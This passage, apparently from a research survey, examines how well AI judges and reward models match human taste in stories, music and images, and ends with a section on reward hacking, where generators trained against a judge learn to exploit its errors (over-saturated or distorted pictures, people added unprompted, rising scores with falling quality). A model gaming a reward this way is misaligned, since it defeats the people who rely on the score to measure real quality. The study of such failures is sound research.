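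Ratings can also encourage sameness even if raters have no taste for the familiar. Karouzos and colleagues had each model write 16 stories per prompt and estimated how many were effectively distinct. The number fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the two fully trained versions. Yet GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The trained models' stories may well have been better, as base models often ramble. But a judge that compares two models' stories one pair at a time, or a person who rates one story at a time, can't penalise a model for writing much the same story repeatedly.

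### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, which they call verbalized sampling, is to change the prompt. Instead of asking for one story, the user asks for, say, five stories and the probability of each. They reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request. If the request is "tell me a joke about coffee", that response is one well-worn joke, but if the request is for a range of jokes with probabilities, it is a varied set.

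For example, given the opening "Without a goodbye", three stories from ordinary prompts all began with a woman called Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about a friend's curt email, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised measured diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level from ordinary prompts. On the poetry task, the preference-trained Tulu model scored about 30% with it, compared with 10.8% without it. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

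| Task | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rather than people, rated the quality of the outputs, using written rubrics. The basic method lowered these ratings somewhat, mostly for smaller models, while two more elaborate versions raised them for larger models. The paper's claim of a 25.7% improvement in human evaluation scores appears to refer to the diversity of the poems.

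The claim that quality held up therefore depends on the kind of judge whose reliability is in doubt. When LitBench's crowdworkers compared machine-written stories, this same Claude model predicted their choices no better than chance. We can't say which way its errors would go. If it favors predictable text, it would underrate the more varied stories, but if it gives high scores to literary-sounding nonsense, it might overrate them. Some readers may also prefer a familiar story about Elara to a less familiar one about the death of the last star.

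Asking for several answers at once may produce much of verbalized sampling's effect, even without the stated probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt asking for all the answers at once produced more diverse sets than prompts asking for only one or two at a time. In Zhang and colleagues' human ratings, the plain list nearly matched verbalized sampling on jokes but scored clearly lower on poems and stories.

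*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) helps explain why both methods work. When GPT-4o was told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it got the proportions right. Across five such tasks, asking for a list of examples and asking for stated probabilities each gave an average error of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 for asking for one answer per call.

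*Gacha Decoding* (2026) notes that a model writing a list can refer to its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. This is a simpler explanation for the success of lists than that of Zhang and colleagues, who suppose that the model recovers the range of its original training text. The success of lists also doesn't show whether biased ratings caused the narrowing.

Someone who wants ten drafts to choose from should probably still request them together. But Springer and colleagues found that trained models wrote less varied stories than their base models even when asked for several at once. A judge can gain by choosing only if the drafts differ in quality, and more varied plots don't guarantee a wider spread of quality.

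### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Different models can also converge on the same ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Across 100 open-ended prompts, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired answers to different prompts score 0.1 to 0.2.

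Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same prompt always resemble one another more than answers to unrelated prompts do. They found that when two answers to the same prompt used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20% to 32% of the pairs also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the original comparison suggests.

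We also don't know how varied people's answers would be. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might choose it as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them. They also found that rewording the prompt, for instance by telling the model it is a poet who avoids clichés, made the answers less similar but didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

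Their criticism doesn't apply to the part of *Artificial Hivemind* about judges. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people rating each answer or comparing each pair. They then tested three kinds of automatic score against the average human opinion: perplexity under 56 language models, the outputs of six reward models, and ratings from four prompted judges, including GPT-4o. All three matched human judgments less well when the answers were similar in quality or when the raters disagreed.

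Jiang and colleagues conclude that current judges assume a single shared idea of quality. But part of the drop in correlation would happen with any judge. Jiang and colleagues selected answers of similar quality by removing those with unusually high or low ratings, and this narrower range lowers the correlation. Choosing the answers that people disagree about has a similar effect. If 25 ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, their average will be close to 3, with a standard error of about 0.28, so the averages of such answers will hardly differ except by chance. The most disputed group also contained only about 15 answers. To show that models have a special weakness here, researchers would need to check whether a held-out person's agreement with the other raters falls by less.

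### What it means to match people who disagree

Besides typicality bias in what raters like, disagreement among raters is a problem because an average can reward work that few people would choose. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a reward model trained on the pooled choices of people with different criteria implicitly follows the Borda count. In this voting rule, each voter ranks the options, an option earns a point for every option ranked below it, and the highest total wins.

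Suppose a model has written a horror story, a love story and a gentle family story. Of their readers, 45% like the horror story best and the love story least, and another 45% have the opposite preference. The remaining 10% like the family story best and are evenly split on which of the other two is better.

| Draft | First choice | Last choice | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror story | 45% | 50% | 0.95 |
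| Love story | 45% | 50% | 0.95 |
| Family story | 10% | 0% | 1.10 |

The family story beats either rival in 55% of direct comparisons, although 90% of readers would have preferred something else. A reward model fitted to these choices would therefore score it 0.20 points higher than either rival. Suppose a generator that was equally likely to write each kind of story is then trained on that reward. By the formula above, with no typicality bias, it would write the family story 53% of the time if $\beta$ were 0.25 and 97% of the time if $\beta$ were 0.05. Averaging over different tastes can therefore cause mode collapse on its own, and it favours inoffensive work.

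A judge that predicted this average perfectly would match people as a group. That would make it good at choosing for a shared reading list, where nobody should hate the choice. It would be poor at choosing for an anthology, because readers can skip what they dislike and the editor needs to know what share of them would love each story. It would be even worse for a single horror fan, who needs a judge that predicts one person's verdicts, as Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues attempted with experts.

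A judge could serve all three by predicting how the ratings will be distributed instead of giving one score. The obvious way is to have a model play many different readers, but models do this badly. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of survey respondents and asked each question 50 times, it gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations of person and question. In *Tastes without distinction* (2026), simulated respondents overstated how many people like a musical genre for 10 to 14 of the 17 genres, depending on which company's model played them. If simulated readers also like too much, they would hide the disagreements that matter here.

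Asking GPT-4o directly for the distribution of public answers worked better, with an error of 0.22 on 100 opinion questions, compared with 0.46 for the simulated respondents. This may not carry over to stories, since models' training data includes a great deal about public opinion on familiar issues but nothing about how readers will react to a new draft. The 25 ratings per answer in *Artificial Hivemind* are enough for a rough test on short pieces. Tutone and colleagues' roughly two ratings per story are too few to show whether readers were split or indifferent.

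## Whether models judge music and pictures as people do

A language model can read the ten stories it has written, but most music and image generators can't assess anything. Someone who wants the best of ten generated songs needs a second model to choose it, so the generator isn't judging its own work.

The two models may still not be independent. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, studied the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores pictures for beauty. LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets, used it to select about 1.2 billion pictures from the web, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on that selection. Researchers also use the predictor to rate generated pictures. A generator that learned from high-scoring pictures will tend to make high-scoring pictures whether or not viewers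 like them, so the predictor isn't a neutral judge of Stable Diffusion's work.

### Models that can examine their own pictures

Some newer models both interpret and generate pictures, so they could judge their own. *UniCorn* (2026) trains such a model by having it propose a picture, generate it and evaluate the result, without outside data or a teacher model. The method relies on the observation that these models can often identify the errors in a picture but still fail to generate the scene correctly, which is the opposite of the Generative AI Paradox.

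But finding errors is different from judging beauty. One of *UniCorn*'s own tests turns a text into a picture and the picture back into a text to check whether the meaning survives. A drab picture of a red cube on a blue table would pass if it matched the text. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the judge compares a generated picture with a caption and a reference picture, and fails it as plagiarism if it nearly duplicates the reference, but it doesn't assess whether people would like the picture either.

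*EduIllustrate* (2026) comes closer to a test of self-preference. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 produced illustrated teaching material, and each scored both sets out of 100:

| Material by | Gemini as judge | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 88.8 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.2 | 81.8 |

The two-way model estimates the own-work premium at 14.9 points, which is the average of the two self-ratings minus the average of the two ratings the models gave each other. A difference in leniency between the judges can't explain this, and their scores for a third model's material were only 2.4 points apart. But with only two judges, the premium could equally arise because the models have different standards, and each applies its own both when making lessons and when marking them. Their scores for typographic clarity were nearly unrelated (a correlation of 0.10), so their standards differed on at least one quality.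 The favouritism may also have little to do with the pictures, since the lessons contain text too.

Related models may also favour one another's output. Koyama and colleagues found this for image captions within some model families, and suggest that reused components and overlapping training data cause it. However, captions are text about pictures, so this finding doesn't show how models judge pictures they made themselves.

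None of these experiments compares a model's ratings of its own pictures with viewers' ratings of the same pictures. Researchers have run the equivalent experiment on GPT-6 Astra's research ideas, so this one would be easy to set up. For now, the useful evidence on music and pictures concerns judges other than the model that made the work.

### Two automatic measures of music

Developers of music generators have mostly relied on two measures, neither of which learned from listeners' choices. The first is the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), which compares two collections of recordings. An embedding model converts each recording into a list of numbers, with similar lists for recordings that sound alike. FAD summarises the lists from a reference collection by their average $\mu_r$ and their covariance $\Sigma_r$, which describes how they spread out. It does the same for the generated recordings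 and computes

$$\mathrm{FAD}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

If each recording were described by a single number, FAD would be the squared difference between the two collections' averages plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. Suppose the reference collection has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator with the right average but a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a FAD of 0.25, as does one with the right standard deviation whose average is off by 0.5.

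FAD can therefore detect that a generator keeps making the same kind of song, which a judge that compares two songs at a time can't do. But it doesn't score individual songs, so it can't pick the best of ten. It also measures quality by resemblance to the reference collection, so a generator that copied the collection exactly would get a perfect score of 0.

The second measure, CLAP, scores how well a single recording matches its description. It embeds the text and the sound in the same space and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher when they match. Herremans and Roy (2025) point out in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* that "upbeat workout music" could mean retro guitar solos or techno pop. A CLAP score can show that both fit the description, but it isn't designed to measure which is better music.

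Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, tested both measures against listeners' judgments. At ETH Zurich, they had 12 models generate 500 songs each from sets of three tags for genre, instrument or mood. For 100 of these sets, they paired each model's clip with every other model's clip and with a real recording. More than 2,500 people made 15,600 comparisons, choosing the clip they preferred in half of them and the clip that better fitted the tags in the other half.

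Listeners preferred Suno v3.5 to all the other models, and they preferred Suno v3.5, Suno v3 and Udio to the real recordings. The researchers converted the choices into a strength for each model, using the formula reward models use to turn a difference in scores into a probability. These strengths imply that a listener would choose Suno v3.5 over the weakest model 93% of the time, but over Suno v3 only 56% of the time.

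How well FAD tracked these preferences depended on the embedding model. The version that used a CLAP model trained on music did best, and the published scores imply a rank correlation of 0.85 with listeners' preferences. The weakest of the five versions reached about 0.48. Two versions ranked Suno v3.5, the listeners' favourite, seventh out of twelve. CLAP models trained on music also agreed best with people about how well the music matched its tags.

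The correlation of 0.85 is based on only 12 generators, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.96. It measures how well FAD ranks generators, not individual songs. The clips were instrumental and lasted 10 seconds, which is too short to show whether a song develops or ends well. For longer songs, the researchers used the 10 seconds with the most energy. None of the generators is newer than 2024, and all the listeners were aged 18 to 34 and fluent in English.

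### Judges trained on listeners' choices

Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, trained a reward model that gives a single song separate scores for musicality and for how well it follows its instructions, which may include lyrics and a reference recording. They first trained the model to predict which clip Qwen3-Omni, a model that can process audio, would choose in each of about 110,000 pairs of generated clips. They then trained it further on a few thousand human judgments, most of them from a set of 4,027 pairs that 31 annotators had compared.

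In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model of the same name using only human judgments of about 17,500 pairs, most from the ETH experiment. The table shows how often several judges agreed with people on two sets of pairs. One set was held out from Ma and colleagues' data, and the other comes from Music Arena, a website where users compare two generated tracks.

| Judge | Ma and colleagues' test (500 pairs) | Music Arena (1,340 pairs) |
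|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues' reward model | 78.2% | 73.4% |
| SongEval, trained on expert ratings | 72.4% | 73.9% |
| TuneJury | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 60.4% | 59.6% |

Ma and colleagues' model has an advantage in the first column because it trained on other pairs from the same dataset. On Music Arena, the three specialist judges scored only about two to four points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not been fitted to listeners' choices. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

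Training on human choices brought Ma and colleagues' model closer to people's judgments. When trained only on Qwen3-Omni's choices, the model agreed with people on 70.8% of the researchers' own test pairs, already more than Qwen3-Omni did. This may be partly because the researchers had discarded about 20,000 of Qwen3-Omni's labels that failed a consistency check. Adding human choices to the training raised agreement with people to 78.2%. It also lowered the model's agreement with Qwen3-Omni about musicality from 81% to 64%, so the model wasn't just copying Qwen3-Omni.

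These figures are close to the agreement between people. When three annotators judged Ma and colleagues' test pairs again, their choices about musicality matched the original ones 75.2% of the time. A judge that scores 78.2% may still have room to improve. If any two listeners agree on 75% of pairs, a judge that always made the majority's choice would agree with one listener on between 75% and 85% of them. The figure would be 75% if listeners were unanimous about half the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 85% if about 85% of listeners sided with the majority on every pair.

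Kim and colleagues also tried to estimate a human ceiling. Two of them judged 30 Music Arena pairs. One agreed with the recorded votes on 19 pairs and the other on 21, while they agreed with each other on 26. Thirty pairs are far too few for a reliable figure, but two people from one research team could plausibly share a taste that the website's users don't.

Agreement depends as much on the difficulty of the pairs as on the quality of the judge. TuneJury agreed with people on 67% of held-out pairs from the ETH experiment and 91% of pairs built from professional musicians' ratings. Kim and colleagues included the musicians' pairs only if the average ratings were at least half a point apart. The gap between TuneJury's scores for two clips was a useful sign of difficulty. TuneJury was right about 46% of the time when the scores were almost equal and about 97% of the time when they were furthest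 apart.

Drafts by one generator are likely to be hard to judge. Ma and colleagues had two small generators make ten clips for each of 2,183 prompts, and listeners compared some of the clips picked by a reward model. For one generator, listeners heard little difference between the model's pick from three clips and its pick from ten. Under the idealised calculation for choosing among drafts, choosing from ten should give about 1.8 times the gain of choosing from three. Either the clips were too similar for the choice to matter much, or the model's scores were less accurate among the best clips. Listeners also preferred real recordings to the picks from both generators.

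TuneJury tends to underrate human music. In a collection of real recordings and clips from four generators, human raters ranked the real music first for musicality, while TuneJury ranked it third. It ranked the four generators in the same order as people did. Few of its training pairs included real recordings, so it had little data on how they compare with generated ones. TuneJury can also score a new generator's songs uniformly too high or too low when their sound is unfamiliar, which distorts comparisons with other generators' songs.

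Language models also make large errors about musical taste when they are asked about genres by name, without any music. In *Tastes without distinction*, the simulated survey responses overstated how much people like most genres. In the real 2012 survey, 19% of Americans liked folk music, compared with 82% of the people GPT-4.1 simulated. The simulations also misrepresented which tastes go together. The link between liking blues and liking classic rock almost disappeared, while tastes in hip-hop and bluegrass, which are nearly unrelated among real people, became closely related.

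This is only indirect evidence about judging music, because the models didn't hear any music and because a model that overestimates the popularity of folk could still choose the better of two folk songs. The errors matter more for a service that tries to predict which listeners will like which song.

### Aesthetic predictors and preference models

Aesthetic predictors, one of the two main kinds of model that judge pictures, use only the picture, not its prompt, to predict how people would rate it. The LAION predictor learned from ratings mostly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. To test what it had learned, Taylor and colleagues had it score about 330,000 images of art.

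The predictor gave higher scores to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits. Of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, known for his Paris street scenes, 208 scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for a high-quality image. Only one of 762 works by Picasso did, and none by Warhol or Dalí. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored even 6. Among images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, 97% of those that scored 6 or more came from five of its 19 departments, and nothing from the African, Egyptian or Islamic collections reached 6.5. Those collections include many three-dimensional objects, and the predictor seems to score flat, figurative images higher, so culture doesn't explain the whole gap.

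A low score for Warhol isn't necessarily a mistake, since many viewers would rather hang a Cortès at home. The audit shows whose taste the predictor's scores resemble, but testing their accuracy requires comparing them with viewers' choices.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, made such a test. They built a web app in which people typed a prompt, saw two generated pictures, and chose one or declared a tie. Using more than 580,000 of these judgments, they trained a preference model called PickScore, which takes the prompt into account. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ a picture, the score is

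$$s(x,y)=T\,\big(E_{\text{txt}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(y)\big)$$

where the two $E$s turn the text and the picture into vectors and $T$ is a scale that the model learns. PickScore starts from CLIP, a model that does for pictures and text what CLAP does for sound and text. As in a reward model for text, the predicted probability that a user prefers picture $y_1$ to picture $y_2$ is $\sigma(s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_2))$. For a tie, training pushes this probability towards 50%.

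Kirstain and colleagues then tested several judges on 500 new prompts from different users. A judge earned one point for matching the user's answer and half a point if only one of them called a tie, so random guessing scores above 50%.

| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 56.8 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 56.8 |
| CLIP, without further training | 60.8 |
| ImageReward, a preference model | 61.1 |
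| HPS (Human Preference Score), a preference model | 66.7 |
| Human annotators | 68.0 |
| PickScore | 70.5 |

The aesthetic predictor was no better than chance. PickScore scored 2.5 points higher than the human annotators, which Kirstain and colleagues call superhuman performance. But with 500 test pairs, that lead could easily be luck. The annotators were also the researchers' friends and colleagues, who didn't know what the users had in mind when writing their prompts. PickScore didn't have that information either, but it was trained on hundreds of thousands of choices by users of the same app.

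There is also direct evidence that PickScore chooses well among candidates. Kirstain and colleagues generated pictures from different random starting points and variations on the prompt, such as adding "award-winning". People preferred PickScore's choice to the generator's ordinary output 71% of the time, and to the aesthetic predictor's choice 85% of the time. If the formula above holds for these comparisons, people would prefer the ordinary output to the aesthetic predictor's choice about 70% of the time. Selecting with a judge that ignores the prompt, as the aesthetic predictor does, may therefore be worse than not selecting.

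Resemblance to existing pictures was an even worse guide. Across nine generators, the ranking by FID, the picture version of FAD, had a correlation of −0.90 with people's ranking, compared with 0.92 for PickScore. One likely reason is that turning up the setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more strongly worsens FID, but people usually find the resulting pictures more pleasing. The best version of FAD did much better with music, so neither result necessarily holds for other media.

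Preference models have since become much larger. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained one on about five million votes from Arena, a website where people compare pictures from competing generators. Their model is a 27-billion-parameter language model that can process pictures, with a small added layer that outputs a score. The votes cover more than 100 generators and run to June 2026, so the model was trained on far more varied and more recent work than PickScore was. Ban and colleagues don't report how often it agrees with voters on pairs it wasn't trained on, so we can't say how much training on five million votes improves a judge's agreement with viewers.

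### An attempt to reward novelty

All these judges learned to predict what people rate highly or choose. In *CAN*, Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) tried to make a judge that also rewards departures from existing art. Their Creative Adversarial Network is based on the generative adversarial network, an earlier design that trains two networks against each other. A generator makes pictures from random numbers, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator is trained to make pictures that the discriminator mistakes for real ones, so it learns to imitate real pictures and isn't rewarded for making anything new.

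The researchers trained their discriminator on about 76,000 paintings in 25 styles, from the early Renaissance to pop art. It gives the generator two signals: whether a picture looks like art, and how confidently it can assign the picture to a known style. The generator tries to look like art without fitting any style. Let $D_r(x)$ be the discriminator's probability that picture $x$ is real art, $D_c(c_k\mid x)$ its probability that $x$ belongs to style $k$, and $K$ the number of styles. The generator learns to minimise

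$$\ln\big(1-D_r(x)\big)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac{1}{K}\ln D_c(c_k\mid x)+\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\ln\big(1-D_c(c_k\mid x)\big)\right]$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is a penalty for having a recognisable style. It is smallest when the discriminator assigns every style the same probability. With 25 styles, that minimum is 4.2, compared with 11.9 if the discriminator assigns 99% to one style and divides the rest evenly among the others.

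The design follows the psychologist Colin Martindale's theory that artists have to keep changing their work because audiences get used to it, but change it as little as they can because audiences dislike too much novelty. In Ritchie's terms, the pictures should be typical of art but not of any style within it. Elgammal and colleagues say that the two signals let the system assess its own products. The generator and the discriminator are separate networks, so this isn't strictly self-assessment, although they are trained together and work as one system.

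In the first of four experiments, people recruited online saw one picture at a time, said whether an artist or a computer had made it, and rated how much they liked it from 1 to 5.

| Pictures | Attributed to an artist | Average liking |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Adversarial Network | 53% | 3.2 |
| Ordinary adversarial network | 35% | 2.8 |
| Abstract Expressionist paintings | 85% | 3.3 |
| Paintings from the 2016 Art Basel fair | 41% | 2.8 |

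In a second experiment, viewers answered questions about qualities such as novelty and complexity before saying who they thought had made the picture. In the third, viewers also rated the network's pictures as more intentional, structured, communicative and inspiring than both sets of human paintings.

The comparison with Art Basel is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had excluded paintings with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, which would have revealed a human artist. They also ask whether viewers had a "style-backward bias", a preference for older styles. If so, the generated pictures may have been more popular than contemporary art because they were less adventurous. Viewers in the second experiment gave the Art Basel paintings the lowest ratings for novelty, so they may not have been judging how far a work departs from the history of art.

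The fourth experiment is the best test of the novelty signal. Art history students compared the network's pictures with those of a version that learned styles but wasn't penalised for fitting one. They chose the full network's picture as more novel 59% of the time and as more appealing 60% of the time. Rewarding ambiguity seems to have made the pictures somewhat more novel without making them less attractive. But ambiguity is a narrow form of novelty. A blurred mixture of known styles would satisfy the ambiguity signal, and the discriminator might reject a radically new kind of painting because it wouldn't classify it as art.

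### Polish, prompt match and novelty

A single preference score combines several qualities, and model judges don't learn them equally well. On clips that people had rated for each quality separately, TuneJury's scores had a correlation of 0.61 with musicality but only 0.25 with how well the music matched its description. Removing the description changed TuneJury's choice on 169 of 2,035 test pairs. Of those 169, it got 89 right with the description and 80 without it, a difference that could be chance. Some of the people whose choices it learned from never saw the descriptions.

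Models that judge pictures have a similar weakness. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes chose a more attractive picture over one that followed the prompt better. Ban and colleagues say that preference votes contain little information about whether a picture includes every object the user asked for, and that a generator trained only on such votes increasingly leaves things out. They therefore measure separately how well a picture matches its prompt. A language model turns each prompt into about 18 yes-or-no questions, and another model answers them from the picture.

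A checklist can also discourage invention. Ban and colleagues use a second list to penalise things the user didn't ask for, but only when the prompt calls for strict obedience. If someone asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, adding a woman or some flowers is a legitimate creative choice. When the researchers applied the second list to every prompt, the trained generator's pictures won fewer comparisons, although the judges were other models.

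Herremans and Roy describe MusicRL, a project in which researchers collected about 300,000 comparisons from listeners and found that audio quality and fit to the prompt explained only part of their preferences. The rest may include musical value, but also personal taste and a liking for the familiar. A model trained on these comparisons to judge music learns whatever combination of these factors shaped the listeners' choices.

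Novelty is especially easy for a model to miss. In the second experiment by Elgammal and colleagues, viewers rated the network's pictures 3.27 for novelty and the Abstract Expressionist paintings 3.03, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But they liked the two sets almost the same on average, rating them 3.30 and 3.38. A model trained only on which pictures these viewers liked would have learned almost nothing about which ones they found new.

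## What happens when a model is optimised to please a judge

Researchers usually measure a judge's agreement with people on work that wasn't made to please that judge. A generator rewarded for high scores during training gradually produces more of whatever the judge overrates, so a judge that was mostly right about ordinary work can be wrong about most of the new work. In this failure, called reward hacking, the judge's scores rise while the quality they are meant to measure stays the same or falls.

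### How selection finds a judge's errors

A judge's score is a work's value to people plus an error. If the errors are moderate and follow a normal distribution, as in the earlier calculation for choosing among drafts, picking the top-scoring work always helps on average. Picking that work can do harm if a few works have very large errors.

Suppose that the value of a model's drafts has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with it. One draft in a thousand also contains a trick, such as a run of impressive-sounding nonsense. The judge always gives such a draft the top score, but readers would put it two standard deviations below average. With $q$ for the share of drafts that contain the trick and $m_n$ for the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, the expected value of the judge's pick from $n$ drafts is

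$$E[V_{\text{chosen}}]=(1-q)^n\,(0.6\,m_n)-2\left[1-(1-q)^n\right]$$

| Drafts | Chance that at least one has the trick | Value of the judge's pick | Value if no draft had the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 2% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 6% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 23% | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.5 | 1.9 |

When the judge picks from only a few drafts, the result is almost as good as it would be without the trick, but when it picks from 1,000, the result is worse than picking at random. An ordinary test of the judge would miss this problem, because on random pairs of drafts the trick lowers the judge's agreement with readers only from 70.5% to 70.3%. Even the 2,480 pairs in LitBench are too few to detect that difference.

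Few people generate 1,000 drafts, but reinforcement learning can have a stronger effect than generating that many. Under the earlier formula for RLHF, training multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty. If the trick scores one point more than every other draft, its share of the output rises from 0.1% to 5% when $\beta$ is 0.25, and to 96% when $\beta$ is 0.1.

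### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more judgments than they could collect from people, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against each one, and tracked the scores the large model gave the output during optimisation.

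They measured the amount of optimisation by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)}$, the square root of the divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning respectively, the large model's scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The other peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level about 2.7 times as far out. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so $d$ is 1.35 for 16 drafts and only 2.43 for 1,000.

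Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results. A stronger penalty for drift didn't improve the best trade-off, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. No people judged the optimised text, and the prompts weren't specifically creative, so the formula may not describe readers' opinions of fiction.

Later experiments with images show a similar rise and fall, even when the judge has learned from a very large number of human choices. Ban and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev only on scores from a reward model they had built from Arena votes. The scores kept rising, but quality soon levelled off and then fell. The best of five saved versions won 51% of comparisons with the original generator according to Gemini 3.5 Flash and 42% according to GPT-5.4. Similar training harmed a stronger generator, Ideogram 4, even more, and it then won only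 27% and 29% of its comparisons.

More votes did help when the researchers combined the reward model with other safeguards. The trained FLUX.2-dev won 54% of comparisons with the original when the reward model had learned from 10,000 votes, 61% with 100,000 or 500,000, and 64% with the full set of about five million. Gemini judged these comparisons, so they show that more human votes led to pictures that another model chose more often.

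### What image generators learn to exploit

The kind of trick a generator learns depends on the judge. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the open generator Janus-Pro with different rewards. One copy learned from the Human Preference Score (HPS), one from an object detector, one from a model that checks whether a picture matches its prompt, and one from both HPS and the detector.

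Most copies improved on their own reward and on related measures but got worse on others. The HPS copy made vivid, over-saturated pictures and became less accurate about objects. Its measurements began to collapse after about 1,200 of the planned 3,000 training steps. The copies trained on the detector or the prompt checker made simple scenes centred on one object, which are easy to recognise but less attractive.

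All the copies produced distorted pictures, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards didn't prevent this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which people had marked one picture as distorted and the other as undistorted. HPS gave the undistorted picture a higher score in 53% of pairs, which is about chance. The LAION aesthetic predictor did so in only 42%, so it slightly favoured the distorted pictures. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs.

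These tests show that the judges can't detect the distortions, but they don't show that training caused all of them. A generator may have made distorted pictures from the start, and training may simply have failed to correct this. GPT-4o rated every trained copy of the smaller Janus-Pro as more realistic than the original. The larger version gives clearer evidence of harm. Training it on HPS raised its aesthetic rating from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered its realism rating from 0.55 to 0.47.

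Longer training can also change what a picture shows. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons, and used it to train the same generator. They also tracked PickScore, which they did not use in training. The reward model's score and PickScore both rose at first, but PickScore later stalled or fell.

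By step 780, the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any. It also drifted towards anime and illustration when the prompt didn't ask for a photograph. Liu and colleagues had noticed that their reward model gave higher scores to pictures with people in them, which explains the added people. The reward model's accuracy didn't reveal either problem. It agreed with human choices on an average of 71% of pairs across four test sets, compared with 75% for the best judge the researchers tested.

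Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, saw the same behaviour with a different judge. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3, a newer version of HPS. After 500 training steps, they prompted it for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. The generator added a person the prompt didn't mention, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score.

One picture is only an illustration, and the broader results are mixed. On one automatic test of prompt-following, training on HPSv3 raised the generator's score from 65.3 to 68.8 for short prompts. On another, it lowered the score from 61.0 to 58.8. One of the largest drops on the second test, from 87.6 to 81.2, was in following a requested style.

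Trained generators don't all drift towards the same style. Ban and colleagues' version of FLUX.2-dev moved towards photographs, even when a prompt asked for the storybook style of the Swedish illustrator Elsa Beskow. Another generator drifted towards anime, so a universal human taste can't explain both changes. They probably result from both the particular errors of each judge and what each generator can easily produce.

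### Two music generators

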